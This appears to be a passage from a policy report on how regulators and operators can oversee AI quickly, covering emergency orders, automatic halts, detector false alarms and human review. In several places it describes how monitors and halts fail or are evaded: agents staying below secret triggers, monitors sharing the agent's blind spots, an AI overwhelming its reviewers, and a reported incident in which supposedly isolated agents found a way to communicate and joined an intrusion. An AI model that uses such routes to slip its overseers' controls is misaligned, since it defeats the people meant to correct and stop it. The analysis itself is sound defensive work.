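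The SAFE AI Act would probably speed up regulators' responses the most, because an evaluator inside the company could see an incident as it happened instead of waiting for a report. However, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so blocking orders would be harder to predict because a company couldn't check its model against a fixed requirement beforehand.

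Meanwhile, the administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

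The accord calls for auditors three months after signature, which is very fast compared with the years legislation usually takes. Oddly, though, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they might check companies against. They could spend January learning how each company works, or start with tests the company has chosen. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline loses little except its reputation. Auditors can't stop an attack, but if the government lets a regulator see their findings, the regulator would already know which controls a company has and whether they work, which could help it act within days.

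### Emergency rules

A rule takes longer to make than an order because it binds companies that have done nothing wrong. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments, considers them and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The process commonly takes a year or more.

The Act has an exception for "good cause". An agency can skip the comments if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and for good cause it can also skip the 30-day wait. It has to explain its reasons in the rule, and courts read the exception narrowly. Agencies often use the exception to issue interim final rules, which take effect at once and are open to comment afterwards.

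Agencies may then give the comments little attention. The Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments*, looked at a sample of major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a draft. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules but never responded to the comments on 26 of them. An emergency rule on AI should therefore expire unless the agency has answered the comments by a fixed date.

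An emergency also doesn't give an agency powers that its statute lacks. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency standard requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later because the agency had probably exceeded its authority. No federal agency yet has a statute that clearly covers the safety of AI models, so a quick rule on jailbreaks would face the same objection.

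The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how emergency rules can work when the statute is clear. If it finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can send an emergency airworthiness directive straight to the owners and operators, who must obey it as soon as they receive it. The FAA publishes the directive formally afterwards. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until their operators had inspected them. It approved detailed inspection instructions 18 days later, and the planes began flying again within days.

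That directive named the affected planes, the danger and what would end the restriction. Operators can also propose a different remedy if they show that it is equally safe. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to stop a certain class of attack from working and let each developer choose how.

The FAA has also acted quickly but done too little. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, it issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a proper fix. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months. An interim measure can make a problem look settled, so somebody has to test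 whether it has reduced the danger.

The FAA also knows who operates each aircraft, and manufacturers must report certain failures to it within 24 hours. An AI regulator could build a similar register of the companies that offer large models online, though not of everyone with a copy of an open-weight model.

CISA has this kind of clear authority over most civilian federal agencies. It issued directive 26-04, with its three-day patching deadline, eight days after the president signed Executive Order 14409. CISA had already tried the method at one agency, so it had evidently done much of the work before the order. This is good evidence that an agency can quickly issue a prepared measure under an existing law, but weak evidence that anyone can write a sound one in eight days. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the directive's timelines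 "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

CISA can act much faster when it has to. On Sunday 13 December 2020, after learning that intruders had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' network software, it told agencies to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon on Monday. It could do this partly because it was ordering other parts of the same government, which have fewer rights than private companies and less reason to go to court.

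Legislators are rarely this quick, but they can be when a suitable bill is already moving. The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act. It became law in July 2026 with a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than 11 months after the Grok investigation began. It covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards to prevent such images and to correct observed or reported misuse. Companies must therefore respond to new methods of attack, even though the law doesn't list any.

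### Limits on emergency powers

Critics of emergency powers fear that a regulator will act without hearing the company, misread the technical evidence, or punish a company it dislikes. The June order gave them grounds for all three fears. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objects that Commerce did not explain its reasons or why it had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected that the government was targeting the company, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

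American courts already have a good model for acting before a hearing. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side. The order has to explain the harm and why it couldn't wait, and it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. The other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. If the 14-day limit had applied to the June order, Commerce would have had to justify an extension by 26 June, the day it began to relax the controls. A seven-day limit would have moved that deadline to 19 June.

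Anthropic's new filter took up to about two weeks, so an order that lapsed on day seven might have reopened the gap. The regulator should therefore be able to renew an order, but only with fresh written evidence.

Narrow triggers would prevent some mistakes. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with other available tools?
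- How many kinds of harmful task does it unlock?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain the method?

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first question, and a government tester could have checked this by trying the same requests on a few rival models. But AI companies wrote the scale, and its first question works poorly when every leading model is equally easy to misuse. No jailbreak then adds much to what attackers can already do, so no developer has to fix anything. In that case, the regulator should act against all of the models at once.

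Limiting what an order covers may prevent even more harm. Suppose a regulator issues ten emergency orders a year and three are mistaken. If each mistaken order shuts down a whole model for 18 days, as in June, users lose 54 days of service. If each instead lasts seven days and affects only a feature that accounts for a tenth of the model's use, users lose the equivalent of about two days.

Publishing the reasons for an order would help address errors and suspicion. Within a few days, the regulator could state the legal power it used and the condition for lifting the order, and describe the jailbreak in no more detail than a disclosure coordinator would. An outside review of each order would show whether the regulator was getting better at judging which reports were serious.

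Political misuse is harder to prevent. Requiring a written finding from technical experts would make such misuse more difficult, but the obvious body to write one in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Its staff might find it hard to contradict their own secretary. A second opinion from testers outside the department would be more convincing, and a judge could ask for one at the first hearing. A government can also harm one company by choosing which reports to act on, even if every order it issues is justified. The regulator should therefore publish even the serious reports it did not act on, so that outsiders can check whether it treats similar jailbreaks the same way at different companies.

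## Which oversight decisions can be left to machines?

Machines can group duplicate reports, rerun attacks and impose short, narrow halts, as long as people write the rules beforehand and review the results. People should decide on permanent bans and on the rules themselves, because someone has to defend those decisions in public. Few current proposals have been tested. The best evidence comes from a simulated stock market, where automatic halts prevented crashes that the usual exchange pause missed.

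### The argument for machine speed

The case for letting machines act alone is short:

1. Some attacks do most of their harm within minutes.
2. No committee can meet within minutes.
3. So either a machine acts in time or nobody does.

Financial hoaxes can cause harm within minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) recounts that a fake press release in 2000 took $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, in 16 minutes. In 2013 hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and automated traders reacted so strongly that shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes. Prices recovered, but investors who had sold at the bottom were left with their losses.

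Many attacks, such as jailbreaks for weapons projects, unfold slowly enough for a person to step in. Harm within minutes is mainly a risk when AI agents can move money, delete files or pass malicious instructions to other agents.

Committees are too slow for such cases, but a person on call can act without one. OpenAI's on-call procedure for its research systems may still take about an hour from detection to pause. Even people on the spot can be slow. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though anyone was free to use it.

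Perez, a law professor, also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure is probably too high, because incidents that someone stops early may never be recorded. When a stop would have been possible, what was missing was usually the technical means in cases involving AI agents, and the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm. Letting a machine halt an agent is therefore useless unless somebody has built a way to do it.

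### Slowing the activity instead

The argument's weakest point is its conclusion, because people can also slow the activity until they can keep up with it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, as well as clearance periods during which the agent's owner can still cancel. For example, a payment that takes an hour to become final can be reversed during that hour.

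Wang and Saxena's experiment gives some support for slowing automated decisions. They recorded how three language models traded a single holding of shares, then let hundreds of simulated agents that traded the same way loose in one market. Each agent decided every four minutes, about how long a popular AI trading system took to make a decision in their tests. When the agents decided every minute instead, they turned a 17% crash that had started elsewhere into a 36% one.

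Spreading decisions out also helped. After one fake headline, 400 agents on four-minute cycles crashed the market in every run, meaning the price fell by at least 5%. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs. But with 600 agents on these varied cycles, it crashed in 97% of runs, so spreading decisions out only raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

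Delays also inconvenience everyone who isn't under attack, and they achieve nothing if nobody uses the time to check. They make most sense for large or unusual transactions. For the rest, the argument for automatic halts holds where harm is fast and a delay would be too disruptive. That argument supports only halts, because the speed of an attack is no reason for a machine to decide an hour later whether a ban should be permanent.

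### Which tasks to hand over

To help sort its tasks, an oversight body can ask whether someone could undo a mistake, how much damage the mistake would do, and whether the public is owed an explanation.

| Task | Can someone undo a mistake? | Cost of a mistake | Need for public reasons | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping duplicate reports | Yes | Low, unless it hides a new attack class | Low | Machine, with people checking a sample |
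| Reproducing an attack | Yes, in a closed test system | Low | Low | Machine |
| Ranking reports | Yes, until the wait does harm | Medium | Some | Machine, with people checking both ends of the list |
| Temporary halt | Mostly, if it is short and narrow | Medium to high | High, but afterwards | Machine, under a fixed rule |
| Permanent ban | Only partly, since lost customers may not return | High | High | People |
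| Changing the rules | Yes, but only after it has affected many cases | High | High | People |

Reproducing an attack is the easiest task to leave to machines, because a rerun produces evidence that a person can inspect. The test system must be isolated, however. In the hacking tests that Irregular ran for several developers, an open internet connection let harmless exercises become real break-ins.

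Letting a machine rank reports for people to read is riskier than it looks. Wang and Saxena had two human experts and a language model rate 15 published designs for AI trading agents on nine measures of robustness and security. The model disagreed with the experts on 53% of the ratings. People could easily correct a machine's mistakes in a short list, but in a growing backlog, they may never read a report it has ranked last. People should therefore regularly read a few of the lowest-ranked reports.

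Software can usefully suggest a new threshold for halts based on recent alerts. But if it could also adopt the threshold, it could relax the only limit on its own power to halt.

### Proposals for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for a closed market in which AI agents trade with each other. The breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking over a shared resource. Responses would range from charging particular agents more or limiting how often they can act to pausing all non-essential activity. Each halt would start an investigation, and full activity would resume once investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The researchers think some automated overseers may need the power to stop agents because people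 can't react fast enough. They did not test the scheme, and they acknowledge that many of its parts don't exist yet.

*AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, sets triggers for stopping agents automatically. The system freezes an agent that uses tools more than 40 times in one task, sends more than 120 messages, or strays too far from its assigned purpose, and keeps the agent's memory for people to examine. If there are more than three freezes within 20 minutes, the system stops the whole project.

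The limit for straying is two standard deviations, which should wrongly flag about 2.28% of normal work if the scores follow a bell curve. Assuming independent errors, the chance of four or more false freezes in 20 minutes is about one in 1,000 for a project that completes 20 tasks in that time, but about two in three for one that completes 200. A busy project would therefore keep stopping with no attacker involved, so the number of alarms needed to stop a project has to rise with its activity.

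Reid and colleagues are more concerned with who can order a halt. A company that runs all the agents can stop them, and companies that share a platform can agree on common monitoring and circuit breakers. Shared monitoring helps because each company may see only a small oddity while the agents as a group are heading for a crash. On the open internet, no single operator can stop a problem that spreads across many services. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a very wide halt.

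A regulator could run some of the monitoring itself. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance. In the first, software beside each model would intervene within milliseconds. The second would monitor the whole company. In the third, the regulator's own AI agents would look for patterns in anonymised data from many companies. Independent auditors would form the fourth.

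One example is spoofing, the practice of placing orders one intends to cancel in order to move the price. In an earlier simulation, a detector trained against a trading model eventually forced the model to trade honestly. This is some evidence for running such software beside the model, but nobody has tested the four layers together. In the spoofing example, the regulator's agents would only log suspicious patterns and refer them to a person to investigate, which is a sensible limit for an untested system.

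Wang and Saxena measured the effect of an automatic rule that froze new orders for ten minutes when the price fell unusually fast within a minute. With 400 agents, the rule reduced the average largest fall after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The pause that US exchanges apply to single shares didn't start in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the average price that sets the limit fell as they sold.

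The rule worked without consulting a language model, which would have taken minutes to answer. None of the 15 published designs describes such a halt. The rule caused 0.6 false halts per calm hour with agents based on one model and 2.4 with agents based on another. Requiring a sharper fall reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

The experiment also shows that an emergency rule should do as little as possible. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss made crashes milder. When the limit instead sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits. Real markets have many more kinds of traders, so these figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting losses.

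Two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, are much less hopeful about halts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a mathematical model in which the monitors see only part of what the agents do. They conclude that monitoring and halting can't change the chance of an irreversible disaster. That chance depends only on how often the agents get into a position to cause one. In a simple version with a constant yearly risk *r*,

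chance of disaster within *t* years = 1 − exp(−*r* × *t*)

A yearly risk of 2% gives an 18% chance within ten years, and 1% gives about 9.5%. The formula does not include the quality of the monitoring.

This follows from their assumption that nothing can intercept an irreversible action once the agent can take it. A delay before a payment becomes final would break that assumption, so their result is strongest for harm that no delay can prevent. They prefer measures taken in advance, such as removing a dangerous ability or dividing agents into isolated groups. If each compromised agent would otherwise compromise three more on average, splitting a uniform network into four equal groups reduces that to 0.75, and the outbreak dies out.

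### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, most alarms from the jailbreak judge that Timm and colleagues tested are false, and the same can be true of even a much more accurate detector. Suppose an AI service handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions. The detector would raise 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real.

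If *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alerts that are real attacks, since 100 true alerts out of 1,100 is still 9%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number would raise that share to about 50%.

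People could check all of these alerts. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 183 hours, which 23 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. But if every alert halted the service for everyone for 15 minutes, the service would hardly ever run, because an alert arrives every 79 seconds on average.

The difference follows from the rule for on-call staff that a restriction should cost less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If the chance of a real attack is 9%, a $10 check is worthwhile when catching the attack saves more than about $111. But if halting everyone costs users $500,000 and an attack spreading through the service would do $1 million of harm, the halt is justified only when the chance of a real attack is above 50%. Pausing just the flagged session, like blocking one account, needs much weaker evidence, so a machine could do it.

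A second detector is one way to reach the higher standard. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both detectors will flag about 98 attacks and one ordinary session, so about 99% of their joint alerts would be real attacks.

### Setting off halts on purpose

If suspicious behaviour alone triggers a halt, an attacker can stop a service without breaking its safeguards. In the illustration, the detector raises about 46 alerts an hour. A rule that halts everything at 80 alerts an hour would rarely be triggered by chance, but an attacker could trigger it by causing about 34 more. The attacker might want to hurt a competitor, demand money, or cause so many false halts that the operator switches the rule off before the real attack.

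Counting separate accounts instead of alerts gives limited protection, because one person can open many accounts. Reid and colleagues report that researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. It is safer to restrict only the accounts that behave suspiciously, and to require independent evidence, such as a successful rerun of the attack, before halting anyone else.

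Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both recommend keeping the exact triggers secret, mainly because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy also makes it harder to set off a halt on purpose. But it prevents a company whose agents have been stopped from checking whether the operator followed its own rule. An outside auditor with access to the triggers could check on the company's behalf.

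Failures of the monitoring system pose a similar problem. OpenAI's research models stop if the system that can halt them fails, so an attacker can shut the models down by breaking that system. That is acceptable for a research system but could be dangerous for an agent that a hospital depends on.

### Shared errors

The second detector in the illustration is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, both flag about 500 ordinary sessions, and only 16% of their joint alerts are real. Such overlap is likely when both detectors rely on the same model. Shared blind spots are worse when a monitor uses the same model as the agent it monitors, because an input that deceives the agent may also deceive the monitor.

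Nagaraj and Lee show why adding more copies doesn't help. In their model, part of the harm from each agent is specific to that agent, and part comes from a fault in the AI model they share. With many agents, the individual parts average out, but the shared part stays the same size whether there are ten agents or 10,000.

One of Wang and Saxena's tests shows how a shared blind spot could go unnoticed. They showed the false Associated Press report to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which decided to sell in 28% of cases. Most of its other replies identified the report as a hoax or mentioned the 2013 hack. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", the figure rose to 96%. The model had apparently memorised the old hoax and couldn't recognise a slightly different one. A monitor built on the same model might pass every test based on known attacks but fail in the same way when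 an attack is slightly changed.

Kurshan and colleagues recommend monitors with different designs and suppliers. This should help, but models from different developers can still share weaknesses. One jailbreak worked on twelve models from six developers, and Wang and Saxena's market still crashed after a fake headline in every 400-agent run that mixed three developers' models. A fixed limit on prices, payments or deletions is more independent, because it doesn't rely on interpreting the text that deceived the model.

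### Reviewers who approve everything

Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer accepts whatever the machine proposes, a habit known as automation bias. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events when the aid failed to point them out. Some also followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better.

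Ordinary performance figures may not show whether a reviewer is catching a machine's mistakes. If the machine proposes 1,000 account bans and 990 are correct, a reviewer who approves all of them without reading has a 99% success rate. The oversight body could test this by secretly adding 20 proposals that it knows are wrong. A reviewer who rejects only five of them probably catches just two or three of the ten real mistakes.

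It would also help to limit each reviewer's caseload and to ask reviewers to record their own verdict on some cases before they see the machine's. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it, so a sudden surge of cases should slow activity down rather than speed up approvals.

### Rules beforehand, review afterwards

The most defensible arrangement is for people to decide in advance what triggers a halt, how much it covers and how long it lasts, and for a machine to apply that rule. People then review what happened soon afterward and decide whether to lift, narrow or extend the halt. This allows a response within seconds while leaving someone responsible for it.

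Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to keep and when to resume.

Some researchers think people would still be too slow. Kurshan and colleagues want controls that adapt as quickly as the models they monitor, which a rule written last year can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight suit agents poorly, since companies design agents to work mostly without people. They also think occasional checks don't equip regulators to intervene in what agents are doing. These are good reasons to update the rules often and monitor continuously, but weaker reasons to let software rewrite its own rules, because people would then learn of a bad change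 only from its effects.

Nagaraj and Lee object that a halt comes too late for irreversible harm, however quickly a machine imposes it. For actions such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, the important question is therefore whether an agent may take them at all. People can decide that before they deploy the agent, without time pressure.

Perez doubts that any single stop will be enough, because an agent may evade it or continue elsewhere. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but they couldn't stop the attacking agents from targeting someone else. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

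Perez therefore wants to require everyone who could halt an agent, including the companies that supply its computing power, to maintain a working way to do so. He also wants fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For example, a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations would need staff who can schedule them by hand when a halt lasts longer than planned.
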